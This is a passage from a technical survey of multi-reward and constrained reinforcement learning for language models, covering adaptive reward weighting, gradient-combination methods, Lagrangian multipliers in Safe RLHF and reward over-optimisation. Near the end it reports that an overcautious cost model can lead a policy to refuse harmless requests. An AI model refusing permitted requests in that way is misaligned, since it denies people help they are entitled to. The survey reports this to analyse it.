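| Liu and colleagues, mathematics | GRPO and GDPO | Equal weights | Three lower length weights |
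| *MedCaseAgent* | GRPO | Two tiers, by judgement | Four other sets of weights |

Four of the five include a test of other weights. That share is probably much higher than in training reports generally, because three of the four papers are about reward design. No one seems to have published a count of how often developers justify their weights or test alternatives.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent methods and describes manual tuning as a basic limitation of weighted sums. Its examples include Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model whose developers added an explicitly weighted length reward to rewards from checkable answers and learned reward models. QwQ combines program-checked rewards for mathematics and code with a general reward model in later stages of training. The developers of GLM-4.5V, which handles images as well as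 text, reported that a weak reward for one capability could disrupt training on the others.

Others can reproduce a balance between rewards only if the recipe includes the spread of each reward, any normalisation, the KL coefficient and the prompt mixture, as well as the weights.

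## Weights that change during training

A weight that suits the start of a run may not suit the middle, because a policy learns some rewards much faster than others. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from using GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to call tools. The total reward was the unweighted sum of a correctness reward and a format reward. The correctness reward levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero while correctness was climbing, and rose mostly afterwards.

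When nearly all responses earn the same score on a reward, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, but with a fixed weight they still affect the update. Adaptive methods reduce the weight of such rewards during training. However, a flat reward curve doesn't prove that the policy has mastered the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.6 per cent on a standard tool-calling test after GRPO training, compared with 31.3 per cent before.

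In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), de Langis, Koo and Kang used PPO to train a model to write in two or three styles at once. Their early method for changing weights during training weighted each style classifier's score by the size of the classifier's gradient. They reported better control of style than with fixed weights.

### Weights from the spread of each reward

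He and colleagues' method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), divides each reward's standard deviation in the batch, $\sigma_k$, by its mean, $\mu_k$, and makes the weights proportional to the results:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

With GRPO, the weights multiply the rewards. With GDPO, they multiply the separately normalised advantages.

When a reward is either 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of responses earn a 1, $\sigma/\mu$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 3 when $p$ is 10 per cent and 0.33 when it is 90 per cent. If 10 per cent of responses are correct and 90 per cent are short, correctness gets a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1. If those percentages are swapped, the weights swap too, regardless of which reward matters more to the developer.

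The table shows accuracy on the tool-calling test in per cent. The gradient-based weights come from an earlier method, described below.

| Model size | Optimiser | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |

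SAW scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than equal weights. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model. This reduces sampling noise but not the variation between training runs, so gains of this size could be chance.

SAW is a poor fit for a learned preference reward, because such a score has no fixed zero. Suppose the preference scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the ratio of standard deviation to mean is also 1 for the other reward. Each reward then gets a weight of 0.5. Adding 9 to every preference score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, but it lowers the preference ratio to 0.1 and the weight to 0.09. For rewards without a known minimum, He and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch, but a single very poor response could then change the weights for all the others.

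Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, use the standard deviation alone, measured within each prompt's group. If $A_k^{(j)}$ is the separately normalised advantage of response $j$ on reward $k$, the combined advantage is

$$\hat A^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_k^{(j)}}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \big(r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)\big)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

The second form follows because multiplying by $\sigma_k$ undoes the division inside $A_k^{(j)}$. Its numerator is the same as GRPO's, so DVAO balances the rewards within a prompt exactly as a fixed weighted sum would. But DVAO divides by the sum of the separate standard deviations, which is never smaller than GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation of the total. With two uncorrelated rewards of equal effective weight, DVAO's advantages are 0.71 times the size of GRPO's. With a correlation of −0.5, they are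 half the size. DVAO therefore makes smaller updates on prompts where the rewards conflict.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for correctness and for keeping to a length limit. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 42.2 per cent with DVAO, 39.0 with a fixed weighted sum under GRPO and 13.4 with GDPO. In tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figures were 56.7 with DVAO, 51.0 with the fixed sum and 52.7 with GDPO. GDPO's mathematics result was below the untrained model's 25.8 per cent, so that run probably failed for reasons specific to the set-up. In another group's test, described next, GDPO did slightly better than DVAO.

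### Weights from the room left to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure how close each reward is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, computes

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^{\gamma}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the batch average and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. The weights $\tilde w_k$ multiply GDPO's separate advantages, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO itself. Suppose half the answers are correct and the length reward has reached 99 per cent of its maximum. With equal starting weights and $\gamma = 0.75$, the new weights are 0.59 for correctness and 0.03 for length, a ratio of about 19 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the ratio is 2.7 to 1.

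Several methods were compared in one codebase by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correctness and length, with two or three seeds per method. The ranges are standard deviations between seeds.

| Method | Average accuracy on four tests (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

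SAW and SA-MRPO kept the accuracy that GDPO lost, but their responses were also longer. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased the correctness reward from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899. The comparison does not include a smaller fixed weight on length, which might have achieved a similar trade-off. The gap between SAW and SA-MRPO is close in size to the variation between seeds.

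This rule does not protect a reward that the model has already learned. If the other reward's weight is 19 times the length reward's and their gradients have equal norm, the length reward falls whenever the cosine between the gradients is below about −0.05. As the length reward falls, its weight grows again, which limits the drop but can make the reward oscillate.

Another way to measure progress is to track the trade-offs that the run has reached so far. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* keeps the developer's weights and multiplies every response's total by

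$$0.5 + 1.5 \tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

Here HV is the hypervolume, the volume of the region of validation scores that the best checkpoints match or exceed on every reward. The term $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$ is how much the latest checkpoint adds to that volume. The multiplier is 0.5 when a checkpoint adds nothing and approaches 2 when it adds a lot. Computing the multiplier requires an evaluation after every step.

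The multiplier is the same for all rewards, so it does not change their balance. In REINFORCE it works much like a change in the learning rate. In standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. The differences reported for GRPO, such as an accuracy of 0.850 instead of 0.832 with one set of weights, are therefore probably due to chance.

### The smallest combination of two gradients

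Other methods compute a gradient for each reward and look for an update that raises all of them. Many build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which takes the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length. For two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the problem is

$$\min_{0 \le a \le 1} \big| a\, g_1 + (1-a)\, g_2 \big|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

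$$a = \frac{g_2 \cdot (g_2 - g_1)}{|g_1 - g_2|^2}$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the solution is the nearer of the two limits.

In the earlier example, the preference gradient was $(1, 0)$ and the task gradient was $(-1, 2)$. The formula gives $a = 6/8 = 0.75$, so the weights are 0.75 for preference and 0.25 for the task. The update direction is then $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.5, so a step of size 0.01 raises both rewards by 0.005, whereas the earlier update with fixed weights of 1 and 2 lowered the preference reward.

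The two gains are equal when the best $a$ lies between 0 and 1, because the shortest combination $d$ is then perpendicular to the line between $g_1$ and $g_2$, so $d \cdot g_1 = d \cdot g_2 = |d|^2$. Both rewards rise unless $d$ is zero. A policy with $d = 0$ is Pareto stationary, meaning that no small step raises every reward at once.

Such a policy can still be poor. Suppose it writes only nine-token guesses and earns the full brevity reward every time. Its brevity gradient is zero, so MGDA puts all the weight on brevity and training stops, although correctness could still improve. A small but nonzero gradient causes a milder version of the same problem. With gradients of $(0.1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, the formula gives 1.05, which is clipped to $a = 1$, so the update uses only the first reward's gradient.

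### Rescaling and projecting the gradients

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO) addresses the problem of short gradients by dividing each gradient by the $p$-th power of its length before solving the smallest-norm problem. With two rewards and $p = 1$, both gradients have a length of 1 and the solution is their average. Each reward then rises in proportion to the length of its original gradient, so rewards with more left to gain rise faster. But a gradient that is almost zero may be mostly noise, and dividing by its length magnifies that noise, just as dividing by a tiny standard deviation does.

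The researchers trained Mistral-7B with PPO on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows scores on one of two test sets, computed with the same reward models used in training.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Reward weights adapted by mirror descent | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 |

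A variant of GAPO lets the developer weight the normalised gradients. It did better than a fixed weighted sum of rewards in most cases when the two weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. The advantage over fixed weights is therefore less general than it appears from the table.

The second method in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* uses gradients differently. It raises the weight of a reward whose gradient is long or agrees with the others:

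$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\Big)$$

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ is a constant that slows the weight changes. In the example, the gradients sum to $(0, 2)$, so the exponent's dot product is 0 for preference and 4 for the task. With equal starting weights and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60, and the next step lowers the preference reward. The rule gives more weight to terms with more influence on the total, so it can make a conflict worse.

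On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B and GRPO, this method reached an accuracy of 0.836 with 650 tokens per response and a clarity score of 0.980. Three fixed weightings had similar accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. In the hypervolume experiments, however, a fixed weighting reached an accuracy of 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity score of 0.970. The hypervolume experiments used a constant learning rate, whereas the gradient experiments lowered it over time and effectively disabled clipping. Much of the method's apparent benefit may therefore come from comparing it with weaker baselines.

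Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, treat agreeing and conflicting gradients separately. When the dot product is negative, they remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_2|^2}\, g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1|^2}\, g_1$$

The update is $\tilde g_1 + \tilde g_2$. If one reward has priority, only the other reward's gradient changes. The table applies each method to the example. The last two columns give the change in each reward per unit of step size, so the signs and ratios of these values matter more than their sizes.

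| Method | Direction | Preference reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1 and 2 | (−1, 4) | −1.0 | 9.0 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | (0.28, 0.45) | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Influence-based weights, after one update | (−0.20, 1.20) | −0.20 | 2.59 |
| ORPG, equal priority | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| ORPG, task first | (−0.2, 2.4) | −0.2 | 5.0 |

When the gradients agree, ORPG reduces the difference between their lengths. If one is 9 times as long as the other, the reference direction combines them at a ratio of $9^q$, which is 3 when $q = 0.5$. With $c$ for the cosine between the gradients and $\lambda$ for a mixing strength between 0 and 1 (not the $\lambda$ of GAE), the update is

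$$(1 - \lambda c)(g_1 + g_2) + \lambda c\, b$$

where $b$ points in the reference direction and has the same length as $g_1 + g_2$. The code then rescales the result to that length too.

This adjustment mattered more than the projection. Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, with group-relative advantages and three runs per method:

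| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Plain sum of the two gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Length adjustment only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The average cosine between the gradients was positive for most of training, so they seldom needed projection. Lu and Jiang also found few negative cosines. In both cases, unequal influence was a bigger problem than opposing gradients.

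In mathematics, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 points over the starting model while using 19 per cent fewer tokens. GDPO ended about 6 points below the starting model. But ORPG computed its length advantages only among correct responses, a condition that had already improved accuracy in the GDPO experiments. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain came from combining gradients.

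### PAMA, a closed form inside PPO

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid separate gradients. For a single token, the gradients for different rewards all lie along the same line, because each is the token's advantage on that reward times the same vector. The smallest-norm problem then reduces to finding the average of the advantages that is closest to zero. Their method, PAMA, first replaces negative advantages with 0, so the solution is

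$$\hat A_t = \min_i\, \max(\hat A_{t,i},\, 0)$$

A token with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 gets a combined advantage of 0.3, and one with 0.8 and −0.1 gets 0. PPO therefore reinforces a token only if its advantage is positive for every reward, and never directly makes a token less likely.

Solving the problem separately for each token can give different updates from solving it for the whole batch. A token that helps one reward a lot and hurts another slightly gets no update, even if other tokens could offset the harm. The proof that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary policy leaves out these interactions between tokens because it treats the policy as a single probability.

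He and Maghsudi used PAMA to train GPT-2 to write positive and long film reviews, GPT-2 XL to give humorous and long responses, and LLaMA-2 7B to give harmless and long responses. PAMA's reward curves were steadier than those of a fixed weighted sum and a variant of MGDA, and ended higher on most rewards. In the LLaMA-2 runs, the harmlessness reward fluctuated strongly with both of the other methods.

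*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* later tested PAMA on mathematics and reports accuracies between 0.34 and 0.38, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for fixed weights. The researchers had to rewrite the method because its code was not public, so they may have made an error. The minimum could also explain the result. With group-relative advantages, a reward has an advantage of 0 when every response in the group earns it or none does, and the minimum then blocks learning from all the other rewards. Advantages estimated with a critic are rarely exactly 0, so this would affect PPO less.

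### Memory and time

SAW and SA-MRPO need only batch averages and, for SAW, standard deviations. In measurements by He and colleagues on the 3-billion-parameter model with two rewards, a GRPO step took 119 seconds, compared with 122 with SAW and 344 with the influence-based gradient weights. The gradient method had reached its best trade-offs with GRPO after an average of 63 steps, compared with 72 for fixed weights, but this would not save time if each step took nearly three times as long.

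The main burdens are the extra backward passes, which compute the gradients, and the memory needed to store the results. Combining the gradients adds little computation. He and Maghsudi estimate that combining ten gradients of 10 billion parameters takes about $10^{12}$ operations. One backward pass over 100,000 tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{15}$ for a model of that size. For a model of 7 billion parameters, each stored gradient takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

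To save computation, GAPO chooses its reward weights using only the last layer's gradients, and the influence-based method uses only the middle layers. GAPO's guarantee that both rewards rise therefore covers only the last layer, and the update to the other layers may still lower one of the rewards. ORPG uses the gradients of all trainable parameters.

### A total that changes its meaning

When the weights change, the weighted total is no longer comparable between steps. Suppose SAW sets the weights for two rewards of 0 or 1, and both rewards improve:

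| | Format reward | Correctness reward | SAW weights | Weighted total | Total at equal weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier step | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Later step | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The total falls from 0.30 to 0.26 because most of the weight has moved to the lower reward. A change in weights can also raise the total when the policy hasn't improved. Developers therefore need to plot the weights and a total calculated with fixed reference weights alongside the separate reward curves. They also need to choose checkpoints by a fixed criterion, as in a sweep.

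The weights can also stop matching the developer's priorities, even though SAW allows a fixed priority weight for each reward in addition to the weight it calculates. For example, safety might have a priority of 5 and helpfulness a priority of 1, with 99 per cent of responses safe and 50 per cent helpful. SAW's ratios are then 0.10 and 1, so the final weights are in the proportion 0.5 to 1, and helpfulness counts twice as much as safety. A minimum weight for safety would prevent this. Multipliers instead raise a reward's weight while its requirement is unmet.

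Noise in the batch statistics can also change the weights. If 255 of 256 responses earn a reward in one batch and 251 do in the next, that reward's SAW weight doubles from 0.06 to 0.12 when it is combined with one other reward whose ratio is 1. Averaging the statistics over several batches would steady the weights but make them respond more slowly to real changes.

Wang and colleagues tested harsher noise by setting the length reward to 0 for a fixed, arbitrary share of responses. These errors make the reward look less well learned than it is, which could distort the weights set by an adaptive rule. With 10 per cent of responses affected, correctness changed by less than half a point under every method. With 30 per cent, it fell by 10.2 points under DVAO, 5.9 under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW and 2.1 under SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$. Each figure comes from a single run, but there was no sign that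 SAW or SA-MRPO is more sensitive to this noise than equal weights.

### Which methods have PPO results

The experiments with GAPO, PAMA and the mirror-descent method in GAPO's comparison used PPO, as did the 2024 work on styles, although PAMA changes PPO considerably by discarding negative advantages. The experiments with SAW, DVAO, SA-MRPO, ORPG and both dynamic reward weighting methods used GRPO or other optimisers without a critic.

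SAW and SA-MRPO would be easy to add to PPO because they need only statistics that the code already has. But a critic that predicts the total reward would have to adjust whenever the weights change, so a PPO test of these methods should include a critic with a separate output for each reward.

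## Constraints in place of fixed weights

A developer may not know how many points of preference reward a correct answer is worth, but may know that at least 80 per cent of answers must be correct. In constrained training, the developer picks one quantity to maximise and sets limits like this on the others. The training code then adjusts the reward weights until the policy meets the limits.

### From a limit to a weight

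Suppose the developer wants as much task reward as possible without letting the average preference reward fall below a level $b$. With $J_t$ and $J_p$ for the average task and preference rewards, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ w_t J_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_p \ge b$$

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with an extra term:

$$L(\pi, \mu) = w_t J_t - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \mu\,(J_p - b), \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

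Here $\mu$ is the Lagrange multiplier. PPO changes the policy to raise $L$. Since $\mu b$ is the same for every policy, this is ordinary training on a weighted sum in which the preference reward has the weight $\mu$. The code then updates that weight with a step size $\eta$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \eta\,(b - J_p)\big)$$

The weight grows while the preference reward is below its limit and shrinks while the reward is above it, similar to how the adaptive KL controller adjusts $\beta$.

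The earlier example with three responses, one correct but unpopular and two wrong but more popular, shows how this works. The task weight was 2, $\beta$ was 1, and the preference reward started at 0.50. Suppose the developer sets the limit at 0.50, so that training may not lower the preference reward, and starts with $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 1$. If PPO reaches the optimum before each update of $\mu$, the first three updates are:

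| $\mu$ before | Task reward | Preference reward | Shortfall | $\mu$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 1.20 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1.49 |

The multiplier eventually settles at 2, the same value as the fixed weight that had kept the preference reward at 0.50. The rewards still conflict under the constraint, but training reaches the right weight without a sweep over fixed weights.

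### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this method on a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with PPO. A reward model scored helpfulness, a separate cost model scored harm, and the limit applied to the average cost.

A limit needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone do not provide. Crowdworkers therefore labelled each response as safe or harmful, in addition to ranking pairs of responses. The cost model learned from the rankings and from an extra loss for each response,

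$$-\log \sigma\big(s\, C(x, y)\big)$$

where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. A cost of 0 then marks the boundary between safe and harmful. Going by this loss alone, a cost of −3 means an estimated 5 per cent chance of harm. Separate questions also produced more consistent labels. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 66.5 per cent of safety judgements, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

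The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost, so one unusual batch has little effect, but the averaging also adds a delay. If the average keeps 90 per cent of its old value at each step and the true cost jumps from −1 to 1, the average takes seven steps to rise above 0.

The code divides the policy's loss by $1 + \mu$, which gives helpfulness a weight of $1/(1+\mu)$ and cost a weight of $\mu/(1+\mu)$. At $\mu = 4$, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A rising multiplier therefore changes the balance without making the updates larger. Dai and colleagues also put half the KL penalty into each term, so its total weight stays at $\beta/2$ for any $\mu$.

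They update the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\, \mu_k\, J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is the average cost minus its limit, and $\alpha$ is a step size. For small steps, the multiplier $\mu$ changes by about $\alpha \mu^2 J_C$, so it changes 100 times more slowly at $\mu = 0.1$ than at $\mu = 1$. After a long safe period, $\mu$ may therefore rise slowly if the policy becomes harmful again.

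Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and people also found the final model more helpful than the original. This improvement reflects the whole procedure, because each round used new comparisons and new reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed weights gives better evidence about the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but GPT-4's judgements still favoured the adaptive method. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum, so the advantage must come from the course of training, from a good weight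 that the sweep missed, or from chance.

### Limits where a reward stops tracking quality

Constraints can also stop a policy from raising a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set each limit near the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues described, beyond which a higher proxy reward no longer means better quality.

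"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" used PPO to train GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text metrics stood in for quality. In training on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best levels for the two together differed from the levels at which quality peaked for each alone. The final limits on the rewards were 0.23 for overlap and 0.48 for intent.

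They compared several ways of using these limits:

| Version | What PPO maximises | Requirement for each reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | At least its limit | Better than fixed weights, though the intent reward kept rising |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference model | Equal to its limit | Slightly better than μ-PPO at the end |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | At most its limit | Less stable and worse than the other two |

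The averages cover five seeds, and tuning the fixed-weight baseline used as many runs as searching for the limits. ξ-PPO also maintained its performance better when training lasted three times as long. Its multipliers can become negative, which makes PPO lower a reward that has passed its limit. Setting the limits 10 per cent higher or lower reduced quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues chose a quality measure that would rise and then fall as these rewards increased. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can hold a policy near a known peak, but it is weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the policy's replies. Finding the peak also requires a measure of quality beyond the rewards. They also tested a search that adjusted the limits within a single run, using occasional quality measurements, and it performed well with far fewer training steps in total.

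To keep the multipliers from becoming too large, ξ-PPO passes them through the tanh function. With one reward, the advantage that PPO uses is

$$\hat A = (1 - m)\,\hat A_{\mathrm{KL}} + m\,\hat A_r, \qquad m = \tanh(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is the stored multiplier, $\hat A_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the advantage for staying close to the reference model, and $\hat A_r$ the advantage for the reward.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reproduced ξ-PPO as a baseline but replaced tanh with clipping between −1 and 1. They did this because their large batches left few updates, and with tanh the multipliers stayed high too long after the policy had met the limit. At $\xi = 2$, for example, $m$ is 0.96 and the slope of tanh is 0.07, so an update that would lower a clipped multiplier by 0.1 lowers $\xi$ by 0.007 and leaves $m$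 almost unchanged.

Their experiments used a 7-billion-parameter policy and learned reward models. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its limit, but the gold reward continued to change. Policies with the same average proxy reward can differ in quality, so holding the proxy reward steady does not guarantee that training is safe to continue. They also report that the multiplier made training less stable.

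### Why multipliers oscillate

Multipliers oscillate for the same reason that $\beta$ does under the adaptive KL controller. The weight peaks just as the reward reaches its limit, so the reward overshoots it.

A simple model makes this exact. Let $x$ be how far the reward is above its limit, and measure $\mu$ from the value at which it should settle, so that both should end at 0 and both can be negative. The policy tries to raise the product $x\mu$ and the multiplier tries to lower it. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the updates are

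$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,\mu, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - 0.1\,x$$

Starting from $x = -1$ and $\mu = 0$, one step gives $x = -1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, and the next gives $x = -0.99$ and $\mu = 0.2$. Each step multiplies $x^2 + \mu^2$ by 1.01, so the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5 per cent. A full cycle takes about 63 steps and makes the swings 37 per cent larger.

A KL penalty can damp the swings. Subtracting $\beta x^2/2$ from the objective roughly models its effect, and the spiral shrinks if $\beta$ is larger than the step size. At $\beta = 0.2$ the distance falls by 0.5 per cent a step, but at 0.05 it still grows by 0.25 per cent. These values are not comparable with $\beta$ in a PPO run, but the model shows why smaller steps help.

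Large steps can cause oscillation even if the policy adapts fully between updates. In the three-response example, raising $\mu$ by 0.1 near its final value raises the preference reward by about 0.02. With $\eta = 1$, each update removes about a fifth of the remaining error in $\mu$. With $\eta = 10$, each update would overshoot by more than the remaining error, so the oscillation would grow.

### Optimistic updates

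An optimistic update uses an estimate of the next gradient, calculated as if the latest change will repeat. The code replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. Suppose the shortfall was 0.30 at the last update and is 0.20 now. The ordinary update would raise the multiplier by $0.20\,\eta$, but the optimistic one raises it by only $(2 \times 0.20 - 0.30)\,\eta = 0.10\,\eta$. The multiplier therefore rises more slowly while the reward is still recovering.

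For the objective $x\mu$ and steps of size 0.1, the order of the updates also matters:

| Update | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| Policy and multiplier together | +0.5% |
| Policy first, then multiplier | None, so the swings continue |
| Together, both optimistic | −0.5% |
| Policy first, then an optimistic multiplier | −0.5% |

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, prove that an optimistic method converges for constrained language-model training. Guarantees for the standard method generally cover only the average of the policies over a run, whereas developers deploy the last one. The new theorem bounds the error of the last policy $\pi_t$ and its multipliers $\mu_t$:

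$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) + |\mu^* - \mu_t|^2 \le C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\mu^*$ are the solution and $C$ is a constant. The error bound therefore shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step.

The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the reference model gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes suitable step sizes and exact optimisation over all possible distributions of responses. For a policy with limited parameters and imperfect updates, the paper proves convergence only to a region around the solution.

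The size of that region depends partly on the minimum probability, which can be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most $10^{-450}$. The guarantee may therefore be too loose to be of much use for a real language model.

In a toy problem with two responses, the optimistic method converged but the standard one did not. Li, Ju and Shroff also trained the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model as in Safe RLHF, using that project's reward and cost models. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO and used optimistic updates for the logarithm of the multiplier. The optimistic run met the safety limit and scored higher than the standard run on both helpfulness and safety.

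The experiment used step sizes chosen to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times as high as in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's step size was at least 12 times as high. The experiment is evidence that optimism lets training tolerate larger steps, but it does not show an advantage at ordinary step sizes. The change is easy to try because the code only has to store one previous gradient for each multiplier.

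### A fixed penalty that switches on and off

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multipliers need constant tuning and guarantee safety only on average over training. They use a fixed penalty weight $\kappa$ and maximise

$$J_R - \kappa \max(0,\ J_C)$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward and $J_C$ is again the average cost minus its limit. The penalty applies only while the policy breaks the limit. It does not accumulate past violations, so it cannot remain too strong after the policy has recovered.

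Pandit and colleagues state in a theorem that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the violation at the optimum below $\epsilon$. The minimum should be twice as large, $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$, because a policy that breaks the limit can gain up to $2R_{\max}$ in reward over one that meets it. With rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is a weight of 200. In practice, they use a moderate weight without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the theorem may not cover their runs.

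A much smaller weight can be enough, but it has to exceed the multiplier that solves the constrained problem. In the three-response example, that multiplier is 2. A fixed penalty of 1 would leave the preference reward at 0.30, below its limit of 0.50, while a penalty of 3 would enforce the limit. The developer therefore still needs a rough idea of the right weight.

A fixed penalty can also cause oscillation. With a weight of 3 in the same example, PPO moves towards a preference reward of 0.70 while it is below the limit and towards 0.16 while it is above. The reward can oscillate around 0.50, and noise in the average can wrongly switch the penalty on or off. A multiplier that has settled at 2 pushes the reward steadily towards 0.50. The theorem describes the exact optimum, so it does not guarantee that the last policy of a PPO run will be safe either.

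In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new method's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5 per cent for harmlessness and 54.4 per cent for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. But Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show which change helped.

The cost model may have mattered more. Pandit and colleagues trained theirs only to classify responses as safe or harmful, because rankings can push a safe response's cost above 0 when its rival is even safer. The old cost model classified only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. When a cost model is this overcautious, a limit on cost can make the policy refuse harmless requests, whichever method enforces the limit. However, Dai and colleagues had found that a safety classifier alone improved harmlessness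 much less than a cost model trained on both rankings and labels. The two groups used different data, so it is unclear which design is better.

### Who sets the limits

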